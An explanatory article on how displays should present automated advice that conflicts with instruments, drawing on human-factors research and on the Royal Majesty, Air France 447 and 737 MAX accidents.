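# Showing Operators Automated Advice That Conflicts With Their Instruments

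## The design question and the terms it needs

In supervisory control, people set goals for a computer and monitor it while it runs a machine from moment to moment. Pilots work this way when the autopilot flies, and so do reactor operators, ships' officers and the crews of missile batteries. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who encountered the problem of controlling distant spacecraft. Signals took minutes or hours to arrive, so controllers on the ground could not steer the spacecraft directly and had to leave part of the control to onboard computers. In Sheridan's definition, operators continually program a computer and receive information from it, and the computer connects to the process through its own sensors and actuators. Operators therefore learn most of what they know about the process through instruments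 and programs, and these can conflict.

A level gauge on a storage tank in a chemical plant reads 60% and holds steady. A diagnostic program, which adds up the flow in and subtracts the flow out, puts the level at 95% and rising, and recommends closing the inlet valve. The gauge's float may have stuck, or a flow meter may have drifted. If the program is right and the operator leaves the valve open, the tank overflows, but if the gauge is right and the operator closes the valve, the pumps downstream lose their supply unnecessarily.

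The gauge value is a direct reading, meaning a sensor measurement that reaches the operator with little or no processing. The program's output is an automated assessment, meaning a conclusion that a machine draws from data, such as a diagnosis, an alert, a validated value or a recommended action. The program itself is called the aid. A disagreement exists when an automated assessment and a direct reading, or two automated assessments, support different conclusions about the same thing. A designer decides what the operator will see in a disagreement long before one occurs at any particular tank.

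### Three kinds of disagreement

When the aid conflicts with a reading at the tank, the operator can use each as evidence about the other. The operator can also look for another sign that would decide between them, such as the level in a sight glass on the tank wall.

Two aids can also conflict with each other. Airliners carry a ground proximity warning system, and in the 1990s an enhanced version with its own sensor information was added. Kuchar (1998), in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, pointed out that when one system warns of terrain and the other stays silent, pilots need some basis for deciding which to believe. Training can provide one by teaching pilots that the enhanced system alerts first by design, so an early warning from it alone is normal. But an error in its terrain database could reverse the order, and pilots might then distrust a valid warning from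 the older system. Kuchar was most concerned about one system raising its hazard level while the other lowers it. This can happen even when both systems are accurate, because one may measure time to impact and the other current distance, each against its own threshold, and either can cross its threshold first. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, later built a formal model of such conflicts because designers had little else to guide them.

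An aid can also contradict the operator's own conclusion while every instrument is working properly. Pritchett (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, studied closely spaced parallel approaches, in which a pilot watches a neighbouring aircraft on a traffic display and must judge whether it is blundering across. Earlier experiments had found that pilots preferred a different criterion from the alerting system's. Pilots and the system had the same traffic information but differed over when the traffic became dangerous, so a better sensor would not resolve the conflict. Pritchett instead tested drawing the alert's criterion on the display as a boundary, so that pilots could compare the other aircraft's position with it at a glance.

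### The options

A designer who expects such conflicts has seven broad options. At the tank they come to this:

| Option | What happens at the tank |
|---|---|
| Show both sides | The screen carries the gauge value and the program's diagnosis next to each other |
| Flag the conflict | A message tells the operator that gauge and program disagree |
| Show one reconciled value | Software combines gauge and flow data into a single level and leaves out the gap between them |
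| Show the aid's confidence or reasons | The diagnosis comes with a probability, or with the flow figures behind it |
| Advise only after the operator has judged | The program holds back its diagnosis until the operator has entered one |
| Fix a precedence rule | A standing instruction tells the operator which source to obey when the two conflict |
| Let the automation override | The program shuts the valve, whatever the gauge reads or the operator commands |

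Showing both the advice and the instrument reading is a form of open display, as is flagging the conflict. Showing a reconciled value without the difference between them is a form of suppression, which covers any design that withholds a reading, an alert or the fact of disagreement. Displays of confidence and reasons are forms of transparency, which lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why it gives its advice, or what should happen if the operator follows it. Holding the advice back protects independent judgement, a conclusion the operator reaches from the evidence without adopting the machine's answer.

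Several of these can be combined. An open display can include a precedence rule, and Kuchar thought a ranking like this was necessary wherever two systems might issue opposite commands, one to climb and the other to descend. He also described switching off one alerting system during a phase of flight that it handles badly. This removes nuisance alerts but makes the handover awkward, because the first system may sound an alert just before responsibility passes to another that no longer treats the same object as a threat.

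Override does not require suppression either. Hawley and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that does everything and ignores the operator. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator only on request, and at level 9 it determines whether to inform the operator at all. So a designer can give the program authority over the valve and still show the operator the gauge reading, the diagnosis and the action. The usual argument for override is speed. In both Gulf wars, Patriot batteries successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring. But Hawley and colleagues also report an "unacceptable number" of engagements of friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified tracks.

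### The case for open display and the case against

Advocates of open display hold that operators can catch a failing source only if the design lets them notice the failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took this view after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket on June 10, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the ship about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. No one was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

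About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, an antenna cable had separated enough that the satellite receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass and doesn't account for wind, current or sea. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch. Estimated positions replaced satellite positions on the bridge console with no perceivable change in the display. The NTSB asked the manufacturer to provide several independent position receivers, compare their data, and alert the crew to changes in accuracy, source and mode.

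According to a column in the process-industry magazine Control Global, engineers who suppress two of three alarms for the same malfunction reduce noise for the operator, but the remaining alarm then needs "bulletproof reliability".

The case against open display starts from how operators respond to a conflict they can see. Pritchett (1998), in *Pilot Situation Awareness and Alerting System Commands*, argued from three experiments that a good situation display and a good alerting system fail to bring the expected gains in safety if they appear to give pilots conflicting information. Operators' doubt can do more harm as the alerting logic improves. One criterion in Pritchett's 1997 study came from developers who improved performance on parallel approaches partly by accepting a logic that was more sensitive to pilots not conforming. Kuchar saw a plainer benefit in giving the same instruction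 whichever system raised the alert, since the operator then never has to deal with the complications of having two systems.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the operator can do anything useful after learning that the advice and the instruments disagree. A ship's officer with a day's sailing ahead can check the ship's position by taking a bearing on a buoy. A pilot a few seconds from a collision has no time to check the alerting logic and may do better to follow the alert.

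### What operators understand, and how they go wrong

To compare these designs, researchers need to know whether operators understood what was happening, which they usually assess by measuring situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. At the tank, an operator with level 1 awareness knows that the gauge reads 60% and the program's figure is 95%. At level 2, the operator understands that one of the two sources must have failed. At level 3, the operator can foresee that the tank will overflow within minutes if the gauge is the faulty source.

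Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, tested a technique that interrupts a simulation and questions the operator about it. The best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes the task at unpredictable moments, and researchers score the answers against those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that administered it as intended. These rates overstate SAGAT's sensitivity if studies with null results went unpublished, and they measure it accurately only if the expected differences existed. A rival technique that questions operators without stopping the task had a detection rate of 64%. Reviewers disagree about whether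 the freezes disturb performance, although none of 11 studies that looked for such harm found it.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but much less informative. According to the same review, self-ratings mostly don't correlate with answers to the probes, and they appear to reflect the operator's confidence and the outcome of the task. An operator who confidently accepts wrong advice could therefore rate his own awareness highly.

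Researchers also distinguish two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. For example, the program reports an overflow and the operator shuts the valve, although the gauge and sight glass both show 60%. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when the gauge climbs past 95% but the program raises no alert and nobody reacts. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated assessment instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The safeguard against both is verification, which means checking the assessment against the readings that could confirm or refute it.

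A parallel distinction applies to the operator's habits over many alerts. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) use "compliance" for what an operator does when an alert sounds and "reliance" for what the operator does when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance. They tested this on 32 paid undergraduates, who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a deliberately difficult gauge for values outside a permitted range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. In the other two groups the aid was right in 60% of trials, with only false alarms in one group and only misses in the other, and the students knew in advance which fault to expect.

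The experiment found the crossover. Students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even in trials without an alert, presumably because they kept looking back at the gauge. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal values than students who had no aid. With the gauge in plain view, they still accepted 35% of the false alarms, while students whose aid missed failures overlooked only 5% of the misses. The groups were small, and an aid that is wrong in two out of five trials does not represent certified equipment well. The experiment suggests that designers need to consider timing, because operators bring habits formed by earlier alerts to each new disagreement.

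### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to separate what a disagreement reveals from what an operator can do with it. Suppose that the tank either is or is not about to overflow, with both equally likely. The gauge is right 95% of the time and the program 90%, whichever state the tank is in, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
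|---|---|---|
| Gauge right | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Gauge wrong | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The two disagree in 9.5% + 4.5% = 14% of cases, and the gauge is right in about 68% of those (9.5 out of 14). When they agree, both are wrong in only about 0.6% of cases (0.5 out of 86).

An operator who ignores the program and follows the gauge errs 5% of the time. If he sees every disagreement but gets no other information, his best policy is still to follow the gauge. He then errs in the 4.5% of cases where only the gauge is wrong and the 0.5% where both are wrong, so the open display leaves his error rate at 5%. It can also do harm. If the conflict unsettles him so much that he chooses at random, he errs in half of the disagreements, and his total error rate rises to 7.5%.

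Checking a third source can reduce errors. Suppose the operator looks at the sight glass only when the gauge and the program disagree, which happens in 14 cases out of 100, and that this check gives the right answer in 90% of those disagreements. He then errs in 1.4% of all cases because the check misleads him and in 0.5% because the gauge and the program are wrong together, for a total of about 1.9%. The check is worth following only if it is right in more than 68% of disagreements, since siding with the gauge is already right that often.

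Software that silently applied the rule "trust the gauge" would have the same 5% error rate as an operator who cannot check. On these numbers, suppressing the conflicting advice makes no difference when there is no third source or no time to consult one, but it raises the error rate by about three percentage points when a good check is available.

If only one case in a hundred is a real overflow, a program that warns of an overflow while the gauge reads normal is right about once in 200 times, even with the same equipment. Operators who have learned to reject these warnings are then usually correct, but they are likely to reject a correct warning too.

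### When both sources share a sensor

The reassuring figure for agreement holds only if the errors are independent. This is plausible at the tank, since the program works from flow meters and never uses the gauge. If the program only reprocessed the gauge signal, the two could agree every time and still be wrong in 5% of cases, so the operator would learn nothing from their agreement.

Partial sharing is harder to notice. Suppose the gauge is still right 95% of the time and the program 90%, but a common sensor makes both wrong together in 4% of cases. The gauge alone is then wrong in 1% of cases and the program alone in 6%. Disagreements fall from 14% to 7%, so the equipment looks more consistent to the operator. But in the 93% of cases where the two agree, they are now wrong about 4.3% of the time, up from about 0.6%. The same 90% check on every disagreement reduces the total error only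 to 4.7%, because most of the errors never produce a disagreement that would prompt the operator to check.

The *Royal Majesty* had an alarm for this kind of comparison. The autopilot computed its own dead-reckoning position, compared it with the satellite receiver's position, and sounded the alarm if the two differed by more than a limit, which the NTSB found set to 200 metres. But according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, once the receiver had also fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log. They matched while the ship drifted 17 miles off its track. The console also received an independent position from Loran-C, a radio navigation system, but it did not compare this with the satellite position or display the two together. To compare them, an officer had to go to the receivers, which were behind a curtain in the chart room.

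## Disagreeing airspeed and angle-of-attack readings on Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* did not sound because the two positions it compared came from the same instruments. In three later airliner accidents, which killed everyone aboard, the sensors did disagree, and the pilots had signs of trouble within seconds. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. The other two aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, with 157.

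The Airbus computers compared their airspeed readings, found them inconsistent and handed control to the pilots. On the Boeings, a control function relied on one angle-of-attack sensor without comparing its reading with that of the identical sensor on the other side of the nose, and repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

### Probes, vanes and votes

Aircraft calculate airspeed from the difference between two pressures, which grows with speed. A Pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the ambient pressure. If ice crystals block the tube, the difference shrinks and the computed airspeed drops sharply. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) from the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet, where a blocked probe can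 lower the indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97 and the indicated altitude by about 300 feet. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two.

Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. It is measured by a vane on the side of the fuselage that swings into line with the airflow. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A warning goes off shortly before the stall. On the A330 a voice calls "stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound, and on the 737 a motor called the stick shaker vibrates the control column. The A330's warning threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster, so in cruise the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below it. The A330 does not display the angle to its pilots.

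The flight director is a pair of bars on each pilot's main display. One bar shows how to pitch and the other how to roll, and a pilot who keeps them centred follows the path the computer has calculated. The bars therefore present the computer's assessment as a recommended action, while the airspeed next to them is close to a direct reading.

An A330 has three Pitot probes, each with its own computer. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they discard it and average the other two. If those two also diverge, the computers discard both and switch to "alternate law", a mode without the protection that normally keeps the aircraft from stalling. Separate computers run the autopilot and the flight director, and they need at least two valid speed sources.

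Using the middle of three airspeed readings works well when one probe fails. If the readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots, the middle value is 270 and the blocked probe's reading is ignored. But if ice blocks two probes at once and the readings are 272, 100 and 97, the middle value is 100 and the correct reading is the outlier. For such cases, the designers added a second check that switches to alternate law if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. A 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack vanes, so comparing them can show that one is wrong but not which one.

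### Air France 447 and the stall warning

The captain of Air France 447 had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying through cloud at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 UTC, the measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds", and a little later he told his colleague several times to descend. The aircraft instead climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. According to the BEA's simulation, its pitch and altitude would have changed little if the pilot had not moved the stick.

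The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By about a minute after the disconnection, all three displayed speeds were valid and agreed. The stall warning had started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still above the horizon. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

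The stall warning was correct, but it stopped and started in ways that made this hard to recognize. In the first seconds it sounded twice, for under a second each time, which the pilots could easily have taken for a glitch. The BEA calculated that it should have lasted longer and then sounded again. It cut out because its angle-of-attack threshold depends on Mach number, the speed relative to that of sound. With all three probes probably iced, the computers calculated a low speed, and the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle.

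A different rule took effect once the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack values as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The rule is sensible because a vane needs enough airflow to align itself and could otherwise set off false warnings. But the aircraft was now falling with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, so air reached the forward-facing probes steeply from below. The measured speeds dropped below 60 knots although the aircraft was moving through the air much faster than that, and the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall.

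About half a minute after the captain returned, the pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the airspeed readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. The BEA counted ten more activations in the remaining minutes of the flight. Pushing the nose down was the first step of the correct recovery, but it set off the alarm, and pulling back could silence it. An operator who used the alarm to judge whether an action was helping would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

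A validity rule suppressed the stall warning, and on the flight deck this looked the same as having no stall. The designers could have kept the last valid warning active or shown that the stall warning was unavailable. Either would have given the crew more information. The magazine Flying reports that the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

### Steering commands that came back

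The flight director bars vanished three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the computers no longer had two valid speeds. The crew did not switch the flight director off. Its buttons therefore stayed lit, and the bars returned automatically whenever two speeds had agreed for about a second. The flight data recorder did not capture the bars' position, so the BEA reconstructed their commands from other data:

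| Time (UTC) | What the bars commanded in pitch | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude | Silent, though by the BEA's calculation it should have sounded for part of this time |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | Silent |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Sounding from 2:10:51 |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Sounding again |

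For most of a minute, the stall warning was active while the flight director bars gave an order that the sinking aircraft could meet only by raising its nose. The bars were in the pilot's line of sight, and the manual instructed crews to follow them whenever they were in use. The BEA found two occasions late in the flight when the warning returned and the pilot pulled back at about the same time. One lasted from 2:12:52 to 2:12:57, and the bars also reappeared at 2:12:52. The warning and the bars both depended on valid speeds, so they tended to return together.

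AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) explained the pilot's behaviour as following the flight director bars. If he did, this would be a commission error, since the stall warning contradicted the bars. The timing supports this explanation only for the later part of the flight. The pilot first pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, and he was still raising the nose while the bars were absent. The command to climb at 6,000 feet a minute came after the climb had started and was presumably set to the rate the aircraft had already reached. The bars could have encouraged him to keep climbing, but they cannot have started the climb. The reconstruction is also incomplete because the recorder did not store the speed shown on his side.

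### What the crew understood

The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, did not recognise the approach to the stall, and never diagnosed the stall. The voice recording supports this, as the pilots never mentioned the stall warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. In terms of Endsley's levels, they perceived the loss of speed information almost at once but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft. By 2:12:02 one pilot was saying, "I have no more displays", and the other, "we have no valid indications".

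Why the Air France 447 crew failed to recognise the stall is a matter of conjecture. The Flight Safety Foundation summarises two possibilities. The crew may have believed that the stall warnings were false, or they may have mistaken the shaking of the stalling aircraft for a sign of flying too fast. The brief early warnings make the first explanation more plausible, as do reports from other crews, many of whom considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation.

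The BEA notes that pilots learn to regard excessive speed as a serious danger, which supports the theory that the crew feared overspeed. It also calculated that around the start of the long stall warning, an arrow on the right-hand display wrongly indicated strong acceleration as a probe cleared. The thrust settings only partly fit this theory. A pilot who feared overspeed would be unlikely to apply full thrust, as happened at the start of the long warning, but could well move the thrust levers to idle, where they were about a minute later. The crew may have changed its explanation during the descent.

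A third possibility is that the pilots did not register the warning. Laboratory work cited by the BEA found that people under heavy workload favour what they see over conflicting sounds, and can fail to notice an alarm at all. This could explain why nobody mentioned the warning, but a recording cannot show whether a silent pilot heard it.

The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s, which offer a rough comparison. Nine of them involved stall warnings. None of the crews appears to have carried out the memorised first steps of the procedure, and their flight directors also came back on, as they did on Air France 447. Yet apart from five deliberate descents, altitude changed by no more than about a thousand feet, and the pilots mostly held a normal cruise attitude or descended a little. So the displays alone did not determine the outcome. The early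 pull on the stick on Air France 447 made the defects in the displays matter far more.

These crews also had trouble choosing a procedure. Air France's procedure was titled "IAS douteuse" (doubtful airspeed), and some pilots in similar events saw no use for it because they were certain the speeds were wrong. The A330's message screen showed the consequences of the disagreement, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change in control law, but did not name the blocked probes. The BEA therefore recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning. Air France 447's crew noticed the lost speeds without one, so its main benefit would have been to direct them to the right checklist.

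### How MCAS acted on one vane

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and in tests they tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes the original design, which worked only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted. When the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

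If the angle of attack were truly high, it would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would then return the stabiliser to its earlier position. With a faulty vane, the reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS activated again after each five-second pause, repeatedly overriding the pilots and pushing the nose down.

The vane on the left of Lion Air's aircraft was a replacement, fitted in Denpasar the day before the accident. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that it read 21 degrees too high and that the installation test had missed the error. Angle of attack also enters into the calculation of speed and altitude, so the captain's whole display drifted away from the first officer's:

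| Lion Air 610 | Captain's side | First officer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director during the take-off run | 1° nose down | 13° nose up |
| Airspeed just after lift-off | 164 knots | 173 knots |
| Altitude half a minute later | 340 feet | 570 feet |
| Speed scale about two and a half minutes after lift-off | The "too slow" and "too fast" bands met | No "too slow" band |

The stick shaker on the captain's side started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued for nearly the whole flight. The crew also received messages that the indicated airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, and a light indicated a fault in the system that gives the control column its feel. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude as a third source. The controller answered 900 feet, while the two displays read 790 and 1,040. This was hardly an independent check, because controllers' screens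 normally show the altitude transmitted by the aircraft's own transponder.

With the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, but it resumed when they retracted them about two minutes later. It acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered almost every movement with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he read aloud between calls from the controller.

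The checklist matched the messages on the displays, but none of its steps would stop MCAS. The runaway stabiliser procedure would, because it has pilots cut power to the trim motor with two switches on the centre console. Pilots were supposed to recognise a runaway from the spinning trim wheel and the heavy controls. But Boeing had assumed that they would recognise continuous movement, and this movement stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switches.

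A minute before the end of the flight, the captain handed over control. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, for about ten seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed for about 24. He was soon pulling with 93 pounds of force. He said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was OK. Neither pilot mentioned a runaway stabiliser, and they could not have known about MCAS because their manuals and training did not cover it.

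A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain cut power to it. When he restored power the problem came back, so he cut it again and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. Switching the power off and on let him isolate the cause without knowing which vane was wrong or that MCAS existed.

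### The Ethiopian crew and the untested combination of alerts

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a master caution came on. HeraldNet's *Safety board: Boeing should reconsider pilots' response time* reports that a recorded voice also called "Don't sink".

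The Ethiopian Airlines crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked. After the first accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual include the effects of a false angle of attack and instructions to cut power to the trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down movement and apparently used them. This was the right procedure, but by then the stabiliser was set too far nose down for them to carry it out easily, and they had to keep pulling hard on the control column. About half a minute before impact, two short electric trim inputs appear in the data, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

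Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement. The NTSB found that Boeing's engineers had made the stabiliser move without simulating a failed vane, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no messages about speed or altitude. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise the movement at once and counter it, so it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA guidance permitted this assumption. None of the three crews who encountered the fault in flight responded as Boeing had assumed.

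The NTSB compared the 737 MAX accidents with Air France 447 and concluded that competing alerts add workload and make the right procedure harder to identify. Among its seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop standards for diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. This finding complicates the case for showing pilots disagreements openly. The Lion Air pilots saw two plainly worded disagreement messages, and both directed them away from the stabiliser.

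### Would a working disagreement alert have helped?

The MAX was supposed to show an AOA DISAGREE message on the main displays when its two angle-of-attack vanes gave different angles. Boeing explained in May 2019 that its software had tied the message to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with the gauge, which most airlines had not bought. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, KNKT's investigators said that the alert had not been correctly enabled. World of Aviation includes this in its account of the contributing factors they identified.

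According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing held that the angle-of-attack disagreement alert was not essential to flying the aircraft. There is a good argument for this view, because the alert would have added to a stick shaker and several other warnings without identifying the faulty vane or mentioning the stabiliser. A pilot who did not know that MCAS existed could not have inferred from the alert that something would push the nose down when the flaps came up. The Lion Air crew on the evening before the crash managed without the alert, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches without it.

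KNKT argues that the alert mattered for maintenance. After landing in Jakarta, the captain of the previous flight reported the speed and altitude disagreements and the feel light. He left out the stick shaker and his use of the cutout switches, and he could not report AOA DISAGREE because the aircraft never displayed it. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for that message would have fixed the fault. If the message had been in the log, engineers would have had a reason to test the vane that night, before the next flight.

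KNKT has the stronger argument for Lion Air 610, because mechanics on the ground had far more time than the pilots to use the information. The argument depends on the captain reporting the message and the engineers following the right procedure, and the captain's report omitted two important facts. It barely applies to the Ethiopian flight, because the vane failed just after take-off and no earlier log entry could have revealed the fault.

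A working alert would have been most useful as an input to MCAS. The flight data recorder stored both angle-of-attack readings throughout each flight, so evidence of a fault was available from the beginning. MCAS could have compared the two readings and stayed inactive when they disagreed.

### The remedies

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with software that compares the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes. If the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. If they agree and the angle is high, MCAS acts only once per event. Boeing also limited how strongly MCAS can push the nose down, so pilots can always hold it up with the control column alone. The FAA made the AOA DISAGREE alert standard on every MAX.

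This rule is sensible with only two vanes. When the software can't determine which reading is correct, it can no longer override the crew, and the crew sees that the readings disagree. Switching MCAS off removes its assistance at high angles of attack, but an airliner seldom flies at those angles. The comparison would fail if both vanes were wrong by a similar amount, as the A330's vote can fail when two probes ice up together.

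With the new software, one bad vane can still start the stick shaker and give the pilots a false stall warning. When Europe's regulator cleared the MAX in January 2021, it allowed crews to stop a false shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. Regulators also wanted a third source of angle of attack, which a computer would calculate from other measurements. The calculated value could show which vane had failed, and a bent or badly calibrated vane would not affect it, but it would be less independent if it relied on airspeed data that the same fault had corrupted.

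In December 2022 the US Congress required both improvements: a calculated source of angle-of-attack readings and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines run from the certification of the MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft. New MAX aircraft must have the changes from one year after that date, and those already in service must have them within three years of it.

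A silencing switch would have helped both MAX crews, whose control columns shook throughout their flights because of false stall warnings. On Air France 447 the stall warning was correct, and a crew that thought it was false could have used the switch to silence the best evidence it had. The calculated third source therefore matters for the switch too, since it would let pilots check the warning before they silence it.

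## False advice that the instruments contradict, in a cockpit and a life-support simulator

A third source of evidence protects pilots only if they consult it before they act. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether people do so when an automated aid gives them false advice. While the crews of Air France 447 and the two 737 MAXs had to work out which of several unreliable displays to believe, in Mosier and Skitka's simulations only the aid was wrong. Nothing alerted participants to the conflict, but they could find it by comparing the advice with the instruments. A research group in Berlin later used a simulator that recorded which readings people opened, so the group could distinguish people who never checked the advice from those who checked it and followed it anyway.

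### The false engine-fire message

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, whose computer screens replace most of the older dials. Aviation Today reports that the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays fault messages, falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, none of which showed a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

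In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots indicated that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken a rule they endorsed, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the shutdowns. But the questionnaire was a much easier test than the flight, because a pilot filling in a form is not afraid of a fire and has plenty of time to recall the other indicators.

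When pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there, according to Mosier and colleagues. A pilot may have believed during the flight that he saw another sign of fire, and so thought he had verified the message. Or he may have acted on the message alone and filled in the missing signs later, from his knowledge of what a fire normally looks like. An interviewer cannot tell after the flight which of these happened, and accident investigators have the same difficulty when they ask a surviving crew what the instruments showed.

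Pilots might act just as quickly on a false sign from any source, so the shutdowns alone do not show how much the automation contributed. Aviation Today cites a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots whose aircraft picked up ice in flight. Pilots with an aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, but did worse when it was wrong. Most of the harm came from following the aid when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

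### Students with and without a monitoring aid

To measure directly how much an aid harms performance, researchers need two groups that face identical events, one with the aid and one without. In *Automation*, Skitka describes such an experiment, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The participants were 80 undergraduates, so the results concern lay people doing a simplified flying task.

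The students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, an aid in one corner of the screen announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted.

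| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False directions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

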